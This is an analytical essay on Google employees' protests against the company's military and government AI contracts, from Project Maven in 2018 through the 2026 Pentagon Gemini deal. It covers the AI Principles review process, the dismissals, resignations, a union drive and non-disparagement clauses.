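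Google could reasonably answer the demand for cancellation by saying that TensorFlow was free for anyone to use, so the Pentagon could have kept the software without paying Google or getting its help. A signatory could accept this and still want Google out of the project, because the petition was about what Google should do.

On 1 June 2018 Greene told cloud staff that the company would let the contract run out. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," Greene said, as quoted in Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). By then more than 4,000 employees had signed the letter. Google kept working on Maven for the remaining nine months.

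### Why Google gave way

Google faced several overlapping pressures before the decision. Besides the petition and the resignations, more than 700 academics signed a letter asking Google to end the contract. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, started its own petition, which also called on IBM and Amazon to refuse military work. PBS News Hour mentions employees who refused to work on warfare technology. All of this happened during three months of news coverage.

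Executives had played Maven down to staff as "only" a $9 million project. On 31 May, the day before the announcement, The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that internal emails put the potential at $250 million a year. Greene had probably made her decision before the article appeared, since large companies rarely reverse a policy overnight.

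Greene's explanation is the best evidence of why Google decided not to renew Maven. *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), published by Boing Boing, quotes a Gizmodo report in which Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. According to a New York Times report in Business Standard, the company hoped to prevent a rebellion by employees. So the protest mattered, almost certainly a great deal. Greene's remark does not distinguish pressure from staff from pressure from the press and academics, but these were hardly separate in practice because much of the coverage was about the staff.

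The order of events suggests that the petition alone was not enough. In mid-May, when nearly all the signatures were in, Google was still defending Maven and competing for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. The resignations became public around then, and the decision followed about two weeks later. A dozen people is a tiny part of Google's workforce, but machine learning specialists were scarce in 2018 and could easily find other jobs. One of those who left said they could no longer recommend in good faith that anyone join the company, which would have worried executives trying to hire.

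Google also had little revenue to lose. Near and Miceli argue that an organization is slower to stop a practice it relies on. The protesters had an advantage here, since Google was giving up business it only hoped to have. Maven is therefore good evidence that staff can stop a small, new contract with a year left to run, but weaker evidence that they could stop an established one.

The victory was also limited. Greene did not rule out other military AI work. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company would take over the Maven work and use Google's ordinary cloud computing, though not its AI services, for some of the workloads. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reports that Walker said the new vendor had passed Google's internal ethics review. Google had no such review process when it took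 on Maven.

### The 2018 principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, within days of Greene's announcement. They set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue. Two of the four addressed concerns its staff had raised. Google would not build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, or technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The other two excluded technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

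The petitioners had asked for a ban on all warfare technology. Google instead said that it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Maven might not have broken the new rule. Labelling a truck in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, but an officer might use the label to choose a target, and reviewers could have disagreed about which was the "principal purpose". The principles also applied only to AI, so they did not cover selling storage and computing power to the same army, which is roughly what Walker described in 2019.

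The principles still had some effect on sales. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to store Pentagon data. Fortune (2018) reported that Google was unsure the work would fit its principles and was unhappy that the Pentagon would not split the contract among several companies. It was also doubtful that Google would win. In March, according to Conger and Cameron, Amazon and Microsoft offered cloud products for secret data and Google did not. An executive who wanted to drop a weak bid could have cited the principles as a respectable reason.

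### How the reviews worked

In December 2018 Google described the three groups that would apply the principles to new projects, products and deals. A responsible innovation team handled daily operations and made the first assessments. It included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, formed a second group that advised on technology and its uses. The hardest cases, and those affecting several products, went to a council of senior executives.

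Google's one-page summary *The AI Principles Review Process* describes how the company reviewed proposals. Any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also looked through new research papers and product ideas. They identified the relevant principles, then weighed the scale of the possible benefits and harms. They compared the proposal with earlier decisions on similar technology and consulted specialists in privacy, security or fairness where necessary. Finally, they decided whether Google should pursue the application, often with changes, and their decision could become a precedent.

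Precedents make reviews quicker and more consistent, and they give employees a basis for argument. If reviewers refused a similar product last year, an engineer can ask what is different now, provided she can find the earlier decision. By 2022 the central team kept case studies on an internal website, which was also the main entry point for requests.

According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the cloud business had two committees of its own. One reviewed products, and the other reviewed deals at an early stage. The deal committee had four senior executives, who all had to agree on a decision. If they could not, the case went to a higher level, so a single doubtful member could delay a deal. But this committee covered custom AI work that went beyond Google's generally available products. By that description, it would not have reviewed a bulk purchase of standard products.

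Credit scoring best shows how the committees worked together. In 2019 the product committee considered a tool for judging creditworthiness and decided that, with the technology and data then available, it could disadvantage women and minority groups. The committee reviewed the question again in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion. Meanwhile, the deal committee turned down many customer requests for custom versions. Google then paused all custom credit-scoring work in its cloud business until it could reduce the risks, a decision that did not require an employee petition. The pause was still in force at the end of 2021.

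Other published decisions also changed or stopped products:

| Product | What Google decided |
|---|---|
| General-purpose facial recognition for cloud customers | In 2018 Google held it back until it had worked through technology and policy questions |
| Visual speech recognition research | By the end of 2018 researchers had changed the work to set out its assistive benefits and its limits |
| Text-to-speech | By 2020 reviewers had approved it with user consent and safeguards on the device, but refused to release the models as open source |
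| Imagen, which generates pictures from text | In 2022 Google kept it from public release because of social bias and other harms |

After the facial recognition case, Google's cloud staff developed a restricted tool that identifies only celebrities, and the executive council approved it. Before launch, Google asked the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) for a human rights assessment, which influenced the tool's design and the rules on its use.

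Google had conducted more than 100 reviews by December 2018. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports "hundreds" of reviews that year, eleven of them for a single language model, LaMDA. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500, over twice as many as the year before, mostly because teams were putting generative AI into products. These totals combine reviews of papers, datasets, products and deals, so they are weak evidence of how reviewers treated contested contracts. In 2022, most consultations on fairness ended in approval on the condition that the team followed the suggestions. This could mean reviewers were lenient or teams brought them sensible proposals.

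Commercial pressure could also loosen restrictions. When Google first tested its image generators internally, reviewers blocked all pictures of people. Staff complained, particularly because competitors' models allowed them, and researchers found a way to allow images of people without photorealistic faces. In 2023, after discussing deepfakes and the benefits to small businesses, Google agreed to offer image generation, including photorealistic people, with testing and filters. Each step had a technical justification, but competition probably influenced the decisions too.

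Google's own staff made all the decisions, and executives made the most difficult ones. In 2022 the company moved the responsible innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, and in 2023 it began to merge AI reviews into its general risk management. Google called the 2022 move a sign of maturity, and central compliance staff may well have more influence over product teams than a separate ethics group. But compliance offices check conduct against rules, so an employee who objected to a policy rather than reporting a violation would give them less to act on.

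### An outside council that lasted nine days

Google also sought outside advice. On 26 March 2019 Walker announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council at a conference in San Francisco. Google hoped to get through the ethical problems of AI without scandals or employee protests, according to MIT Technology Review (2019). Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former US diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year to discuss topics such as facial recognition. Vox's account, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, also lists military uses of AI among the topics.

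Protest over the council's members began almost at once. Many employees objected to Kay Coles James's positions on transgender people and immigrants. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 signatories. Another member, Dyan Gibbens, ran a drone company, which revived the argument over Maven. A third person declined the invitation within a week, Time reported. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying it could not function as the company had wanted "in the current environment".

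The petitioners had asked Google to remove only James, but Google dissolved the whole council, perhaps because keeping her would have prolonged the protest and removing her would have started another among conservatives. Google had not explained how it chose the members, so it could not cite any criteria when people criticized its choices. Ellen Pao, the founder of the diversity group Project Include, also criticized Google for not telling members whom they would be working with.

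Several experts interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* thought the council's design was faulty anyway. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, said that such a body needs authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that engineers revise constantly. These objections apply even more strongly to contracts, because the four meetings between April and December would have been up to three months apart and Google's announcement gave employees no way to bring the council a case. If the council had survived, it would probably have advised on general policy and learned about individual deals from press reports.

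### Warnings before Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, announced in May 2021, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Several months before the announcement, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants prepared documents for executives, which stayed confidential until the New York Times reported on them in December 2024. According to The Verge's *Internal Google documents reveal concerns about its cloud contract with Israel*, the advisers warned that the cloud services might help someone violate human rights, and mentioned Israeli activity in the West Bank. They also worried about the company's reputation.

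Some of the warnings concerned the contract itself. A reprint of the Times report in Deccan Herald describes a fear that Google would have to accept "onerous" risks. Google might clash with foreign or international authorities if they asked for Israeli data, and the terms might even require it to breach international legal orders. A lawyer reading the draft would notice this kind of danger, which a human rights reviewer could easily miss.

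BSR, which had assessed the celebrity tool, advised Google not to provide AI to the Israeli military. Its consultants thought Google would have little idea how its Israeli customers used the technology, and recommended due diligence to check that customers used it as intended. According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), a confidential internal report shows that Google knew before signing that it could not control how Israel and its military would use the services. A lawyer interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* called this incompatible with the UN's non-binding guiding principles on business and human rights, under which companies should keep assessing their effects.

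Google defended the contract in April 2024, saying that Nimbus was for Israeli ministries that used its commercial cloud and agreed to comply with its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It added that the work was "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. But Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that Israeli contract documents obtained by The Intercept refer to "adjusted" terms of service instead of the general ones. If the adjusted terms are looser, a customer could comply with the contract while doing something that Google's public policy forbids, and an employee who reported this as a violation might be wrong about which rules applied.

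None of this proves that anyone used Nimbus to violate human rights. The OECD's *Project Nimbus* (2024), an entry in its database of AI incidents, classes the contract as a hazard because the reporting describes a credible risk but no specific harm. But a pre-contract review is meant to identify risks before harm occurs, and by that standard Google's advisers did their job. They had access to the draft terms, identified the problems months before the announcement, and wrote for the executives who could act. The process seems to have failed when those executives made the decision. They went ahead, which amounts to an override, and do not appear to have secured the limits that BSR recommended. They may have had good reasons, which a rule like the one in Turner's framework would have required them to put in writing.

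Confidentiality also kept staff who had campaigned against Nimbus since 2021 from learning that the company's own lawyers and consultants had raised many of the same objections. Executives answered the campaign with assurances about the terms of service. If staff had known about the internal objections, the argument inside Google would have been about whether the safeguards were good enough, and nobody could have dismissed the critics as uninformed.

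### The sit-ins and dismissals

On 16 April 2024 employees opposed to Nimbus held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. The protesters in Sunnyvale occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene as head of the cloud business. After about ten hours police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more over the following week. No Tech for Apartheid, the group that organized the protest, said Google dismissed about 50 employees in total.

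Google said it had dismissed the employees for physically impeding their colleagues' work and keeping them out of company facilities. It said everyone dismissed had been personally involved in disruptive activity inside its buildings. The organizers said some of them had only been bystanders, and some workers took the dispute to the US labour board. In a memo to all staff that week, Pichai wrote that Google was a business and not a place to disrupt coworkers or "debate politics".

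Many employers would dismiss people for occupying an executive's office, and no escalation channel could promise to protect a sit-in. But employees at other sites would have heard that Google had fired dozens of Nimbus opponents long before they learned what each person had done, and would probably have concluded that opposing the contract was risky. The doubt about bystanders added to that fear, because it suggested that even standing near a protest could get someone fired. Google could have limited the damage by telling staff, in the same memo, where to take an objection to the contract and who would answer it.

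The protest did not end the Nimbus contract. The deal was much larger than Maven, had been running for three years, and had no upcoming expiry date for opponents to focus on. Google had also laid off thousands of people since 2023, which made resigning or threatening to resign less effective.

### The DeepMind letter

On 16 May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory's staff, sent its leaders a letter about Google's reported contracts with military organizations. They argued that military work went against the AI Principles and damaged DeepMind's standing in responsible AI, and said that their concern was not the politics of any particular conflict. DeepMind's staff had a particular reason to feel misled, because when Google bought the company in 2014, its founders had obtained a promise that DeepMind's technology would not be used for military or surveillance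 purposes.

The signatories asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate claims that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google's cloud, cut off any military user's access to DeepMind technology, and set up a new governance body to prevent such use in future. The last request is unusual because employees who petition about a deal mostly just want the company to drop it. The signatories also wanted a permanent body that would address later deals without the need for another letter, which implied that they thought Google's existing reviews were not doing so.

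The signatories had identified a gap within Google. DeepMind's researchers built the models and the cloud business sold them, so a promise by DeepMind's leaders did not necessarily bind the salespeople. At a staff meeting in June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, replied that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to follow Google's terms of service. The signatories had asked what Google's customers were doing, but most of her reply was about DeepMind's own work. When the letter became public in August, several employees said they had received no meaningful response.

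Ibrahim did answer, in front of the staff, but the signatories had nobody who was required to investigate and report by a set date. They also said little in their proposal about who would appoint the new body or whether it could overrule the cloud business, which it would have needed to do to be of any use.

### Fewer forums and fewer pledges

Staff had learned of Maven through a mailing list, and over the following years Google made it harder for that to happen again. In August 2019 it issued guidelines that discouraged employees from disrupting the workday with arguments about politics or the news. That November Pichai cut the weekly all-staff meeting to once a month and limited it to products and business. Employees had used the meeting to question executives about Maven. Pichai said he made the changes because people kept leaking the discussions and only about a quarter of the staff still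 watched.

Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, thinks Google learned from the dispute to control internal communication. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), by the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan, she said that Google "decommissioned a lot of the internal mailing lists" and the internal social network. "It is harder to organize internally now," Laura Nolan said. Google may have had ordinary reasons for retiring old software, and a company with well over 100,000 employees can't have all of them debate every contract. But the lists had partly served as an escalation channel, because staff could use them to learn about a deal and find out how many colleagues shared their doubts, neither of which was possible through the official review process.

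On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post, writing that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people and that a global competition to lead in it was under way. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

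Their argument has some force. If democracies will have military AI anyway, a company that refuses to supply it leaves the work to others, who may be less careful. Google had made a similar argument to staff in 2018, when it pointed out that the Pentagon could use TensorFlow without its help. But the argument only supports working with some governments on some military projects. Google could have written a narrower rule to permit that, without dropping its exclusion of surveillance that violates international norms. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), US senators told Pichai that Google seemed to be reversing a key promise.

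Google's 2023 progress update included a caveat next to the exclusions: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." This gave employees little warning, since few people would have read it as notice that the whole list might disappear.

The new text still committed Google to human oversight, to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and to going ahead only where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Reviewers could still turn down a project on these grounds, but they would have to win an argument about benefits and risks each time, often against executives who could put a figure on the benefits. The change came nine months after the DeepMind signatories had cited the principles in opposing military contracts, and a little over a year before Google signed its classified Gemini deal with the Pentagon.

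## Google's two Pentagon decisions of 2026

In February 2026 Google left a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review. In late April it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, although about 600 employees had asked it to refuse. Some of those employees had been campaigning against such a contract for two months, but most of the 600 probably didn't hear about the drone contest until it was over.

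### The drone contest

The Pentagon offered $100 million in prizes for technology that would let people control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's entry was among the successful submissions, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). On 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, Google told the government it was withdrawing. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

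Most likely the reviewers objected and executives agreed with them, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the review caused the withdrawal. Google could surely have found the engineers for a contest in which it had just done well, and "resourcing" is the sort of excuse a supplier gives a customer it still hopes to sell to. If the review did cause the withdrawal, Google's reviewers could still stop a weapons project a year after the company deleted its written exclusion of weapons, and they did so within weeks, before Google had committed itself.

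The polite excuse kept most employees from citing the withdrawal as a precedent until Bloomberg published its story on 28 April, a day after the press reported the Gemini deal. The research scientist Alex Turner began campaigning against that deal in late February, about two weeks after Google left the contest. He spent two months urging Google to stick to a limit on autonomous weapons, apparently without knowing that it had just done so by withdrawing.

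### What Google signed in April

Google had been working toward the Gemini deal for some time. In May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Google's cloud business said that the government had authorized its isolated systems for classified work and that customers could use Gemini on them up to the Top Secret level. By late February 2026, the press was reporting that Google had accepted "all lawful purposes" terms for its unclassified Pentagon work and was close to accepting them for classified work.

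The contract does mention the uses that staff feared most. It states that Google does not intend its models for mass spying inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control, and that the Pentagon "should not" use them for either. Legal experts told Nolan that these clauses do not legally bind the Pentagon, though the BBC described them as limits. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google has to remove any safety filter in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. Bullock said that OpenAI's contract, by comparison, seemed to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, though other parts of it might undermine that guarantee.

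### Turner's escalation

In January, after federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis, Turner began campaigning to end Google's cloud sales to the Department of Homeland Security. The campaign widened in late February, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use". In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that he ruled out the usual tactics because Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement and, he thought, would not much mind losing a hundred ordinary engineers. He thought the company would care more about losing Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, so Turner hoped he would threaten to leave.

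The plan relied on what Hirschman called exit, but by a single person. Turner didn't rely on a larger group because Google could break up a coalition by offering a few members big retention bonuses, and the others, unsure who was still committed, would give up. Several senior colleagues did quietly promise to support him if Dean acted first.

| Date in 2026 | What Turner did | Response | Evidence besides Turner |
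|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Messaged Dean about sales to Homeland Security | Dean suggested emailing three chief executives, who never replied | None |
| 26 February | Posted against "all lawful use" in a DeepMind discussion channel | More than 125 heart reactions | None |
| Late February | Organized a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal | About 250 signatures within a day or two | New York Times report |
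| 9 March | Recruited signatories for a court brief supporting Anthropic | Dean signed | Fortune report |
| 17 March | Had lunch with Dean and proposed that he lead a review body | Dean did not take up the idea | None |
| 1 April | Messaged Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, with a written proposal | Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it | None |
| April | Chased the two policy staff | Their subordinates said an answer would take months | None |
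| Late April | Joined more than 600 colleagues in a letter to Sundar Pichai | Google signed the contract | Several news reports |

Turner wrote this account after he had left in protest, and the colleagues he criticizes might remember events differently. News reports support the public parts. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, confirmed that Dean and more than 30 other employees of the two companies had signed, in a personal capacity, the brief backing Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon for blacklisting it. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan supported Turner's claim that Google never announced the deal internally, and said many staff still did not know about it a week later. Only Turner has described the lunch, most of which he kept private, and the exchange with Hassabis.

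Turner's two published versions also differ on how far the proposal got. In the longer one, Hassabis's lieutenants "never evaluated" it. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* mentions an initial review by relatively junior staff, after which the senior staff never got back to him. Turner says the junior reviewers seemed excited about the proposal, but concedes that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

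Google handled the proposal less well than the drone review. It could reach an ethical judgement about a contract within weeks when the question came up through its own review process. An employee's question had no place in that process and depended on two busy people answering their messages. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because Turner had sent 25 pages proposing a new oversight body, which takes longer to assess than a single bid. But he had warned them that the deal might be close, and had asked only that they decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again. He had also offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions.

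Assurances from managers also slowed the opposition. Turner writes that throughout March senior managers told him not to worry, because Google's leaders cared about the same things and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He circulated a memo arguing that they would, but persuaded almost nobody senior. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, similarly told Bloomberg that the company had responded to staff by encouraging them to trust leadership, but "it's all left very broad", as reported in IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. The managers may have been sincere, but anyone who believed them had no reason to object until the contract was signed.

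Turner's inferences about what Dean did in private are less well supported. He guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because a threat would have secured at least some binding limits in the contract. But Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused the limits he had proposed, so Dean could have made the threat and failed to change the contract. OpenAI's apparently stronger terms are some evidence that a determined executive could have obtained more, but little evidence of whether Dean tried.

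### Hesitation at the Pentagon

Staff dissent at Google worried some Pentagon officials. The New York Times, in a passage that Turner reproduces, reported on 18 March that they were reluctant to rely on the company. Two people familiar with the discussions attributed this to Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018. A former official said that Google employees' signatures on the Anthropic brief had added to these concerns, and that some people in the administration feared Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

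Turner recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the brief and brought Dean to it, so he can fairly claim to have caused some of this hesitation. The hesitation is the clearest effect of the campaign, and it came from a court filing by people acting outside every internal channel. The Maven protest was also still affecting Google's reputation as a supplier eight years later.

The officials' hesitation may not have helped the protesters, however. A buyer who fears that a supplier's staff will force the company to back out has reason to demand terms that the supplier cannot revoke. Google's contract includes terms that such a buyer would want. It denies Google a veto and requires it to adjust its safety filters on request, though no report connects those clauses to the officials' worries.

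### The letter and Google's answer

The April letter asked Pichai to reject all classified work. Its signatories wrote that this was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with inhumane or extremely harmful uses. They reasoned that nobody at Google can check what happens on a classified network. The demand was broader than earlier ones from staff. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had previously signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse only domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal targeting. Executives who considered some classified work useful and harmless could reject the broader demand without discussing the uses that worried people most. Turner thought a ban on all classified contracts drew the line in the wrong place, but he signed because he preferred it to having no line.

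Google's main answer to staff was a memo from Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, saying that the company "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue. The anonymous researcher told Nolan that the closest thing to a reply was a memo about responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. Signatories could learn from such a memo that Google disagreed with their letter, but not why it had accepted these terms.

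Google gave the BBC a more procedural defence in October, saying that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. If that is right, somebody reviewed the Gemini deal and either approved it or was overruled by an executive. The statement doesn't reveal which. Turner describes trying for a week to escalate through management before he wrote to Hassabis directly, and never mentions a formal channel for objecting to a contract. Google may have one that he didn't know about or thought would be useless for this purpose.

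Turner quotes Hassabis as telling an interviewer after the 2025 revision that "nothing's changed about our principles". This is hard to reconcile with the revision, in which Google removed the exclusions of weapons and surveillance. A charitable reading is that Hassabis meant the underlying test, that benefits should substantially outweigh harms, and saw the old exclusions as one application of it. Even so, employees had lost a written rule they could cite.

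Hassabis also distrusted formal oversight, for considered reasons. When DeepMind joined Google in 2014, he wanted safeguards that did not depend on anyone's goodwill, and he later tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, which Pichai refused. He came to think that such a board probably "wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that it was better to build trust and take part in decisions himself. Boards do fail under pressure, as Google's own advisory council did in 2019. But an executive who takes part in a decision faces the same pressure, also has ties to colleagues and a large holding of company shares, and outsiders cannot tell whether he objected. Hassabis had a say in April, and the contract contained no binding limit on the uses his staff had raised. Employees have no way to know whether he prevented something worse.

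### Why the outcomes differed

The most convincing difference between the two decisions is that the drone contest had a stated use. A reviewer of a proposal for voice-controlled drone swarms knows roughly what the finished product will do, but a reviewer of a Gemini licence has to weigh known benefits against uses that the customer has not yet thought of or will not disclose. As Turner argues, Google cannot judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms if it does not know what the lawful purposes will be. No later request will prompt Google to make that judgment either, because the Pentagon does not need to call Google before using the model to choose a target.

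But Google did not have to accept such a general licence. The contract names domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the negotiators had foreseen both uses. They could have treated them as the reviewers had apparently treated drone swarms, and made the sentences about them binding.

Google's two decisions differed more in how much it had already committed than in the stage of the deal. It left the contest before winning anything, at a small cost for a company of its size. It could also have walked away from the Gemini contract, which was unsigned throughout February and March and for most of April. But it had already prepared its systems for classified work and was supplying the Pentagon with unclassified AI, so walking away would have meant refusing an existing customer.

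Secrecy does little to explain the difference in outcome, because Google kept both projects from most of its staff, and they knew far more about the deal they failed to stop. But secrecy probably did make the protest smaller. The anonymous researcher said some colleagues had not even heard of the April letter, because nobody at Google was officially discussing the contract. The letter eventually gathered around 1,000 names, compared with more than 4,000 for the Maven petition, when Google was smaller.

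By April Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for its classified networks. If rivals will supply the Pentagon anyway, a refusal looks like a loss of business with no gain in safety, an argument that was much weaker in 2018. Turner replies that a refusal by Google, alongside Anthropic's, could have changed what the industry was willing to accept. He may be right, but an executive deciding alone in April could not count on others to follow. Google's terms also seem to have been weaker than OpenAI's, which competition cannot explain.

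The government was also putting pressure on AI contractors. A Pentagon memo of 9 January gave them 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use". No company is known to have suffered for leaving the drone contest, but in late February, two weeks after Google left it, the administration punished Anthropic for rejecting the licence terms, and Anthropic lost its government contracts. Google was also fighting antitrust cases brought by the same government. Turner thinks so many senior people stayed quiet partly because they feared the administration, and Google's defenders say that refusing could have carried serious legal and business risks. Still, Google signed about ten weeks before the deadline, so the deadline alone did not determine when it signed.

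The unstated uses and the government pressure together explain most of the difference between the two decisions, but two cases are too few to show how much each mattered. The evidence so far suggests that Google's ethics review works when the use is obvious and the company risks little by refusing. A contract for a named weapon, offered under the same threat, would better test whether the review can withstand pressure.

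### Resignations and a union

The dozen or so people who resigned over Maven left at about the same time, whereas the departures of 2026 were spread over half a year. Turner left on 9 June. Three days later, Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, reported that a Google director was leaving over the military contracts and had called the decision "unavoidable". The director was René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security. When Turner published his essay, Mayrhofer was the only other person that Turner knew of who had left over the deal.

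Dean left Google by early August. Turner added a note to his essay welcoming the departure as honouring the 2018 pledge, while acknowledging that no public information linked it to the Pentagon. Dean left more than three months after the contract was signed, so his departure cannot show whether a threat to leave in March would have worked. An executive can respond to a threat by trying to prevent the departure, but cancelling the contract after Dean had left might not bring him back.

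Two more DeepMind researchers left in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for deploying AI safely in military and classified settings. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped working just after the April deal, using sick leave and holiday, and formally left on 20 October. She also objected to Project Nimbus. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to, without giving a number. These departures may have hurt particular teams, but they were staggered, and by 2026 Google had less to fear from them. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs and the hope of replacing engineers with AI had weakened employees' position across the industry.

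DeepMind's British staff tried to turn a one-off protest into permanent bargaining power. In early May they voted by 98% to unionize, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal* (2026). They wanted Google to end military use of its AI, restore the weapons pledge and create an independent ethics body. DeepMind staff had also asked for a new governance body in their letter two years earlier. Fortune (2026) also describes a tactic in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini, which would put pressure on Google without anyone having to resign.

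Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* reports that Google acknowledged the request for recognition but said no formal vote had taken place. That can be consistent with the vote in May, which was not a statutory ballot. The unions' application to the Central Arbitration Committee, reported in November, could lead to one. Recognition would require Google to meet staff for negotiations, but unions normally bargain over pay and conditions, and it is far from clear that they could make Google negotiate about its customers.

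Google meanwhile moved staff who might have heard such objections. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes the transfer of a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs. Critics feared that the team would lose independence and access to the researchers' work. Closer contact with the people who deal with governments could let the team learn of contracts earlier, but it would be assessing deals from inside a department whose job includes maintaining good relations with governments.

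### Fear of speaking, and one concession

Turner avoided the press during his campaign. He understood that Google disapproved of people organizing directly through its large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted to his posts with a heart and approached them privately about the petition. This worked quickly, but it could reach only people who already read the channel and were willing to react under their own names.

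Liguori tried to raise Nimbus more openly. In August 2025 she returned from maternity leave to a team that looked for socially beneficial uses of AI. She wrote to her colleagues about the contract and asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Liguori then posted news articles in internal channels. By her account, Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking a policy against "aggressive language". An employer can reasonably moderate its message boards, and many colleagues would have found the word offensive or wrong, but the meeting she had asked for would have been a more orderly place for the argument.

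She was prepared to lose her job for her activism, but she told Breese that she was more worried about being sued by Google, because her contract barred her from criticizing the company for the rest of her life. She spoke to the press in October anyway. Her British colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion about them, and some compared the rule to Orwell's *1984*. One told the Washington Post that if the clause could not be enforced, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). This employee spoke anonymously, as did the researcher who described the April letter to Fortune.

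In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. A spokesperson said Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) noted that Google had also dropped the lifelong part of the ban from new hires' contracts, but not from existing ones.

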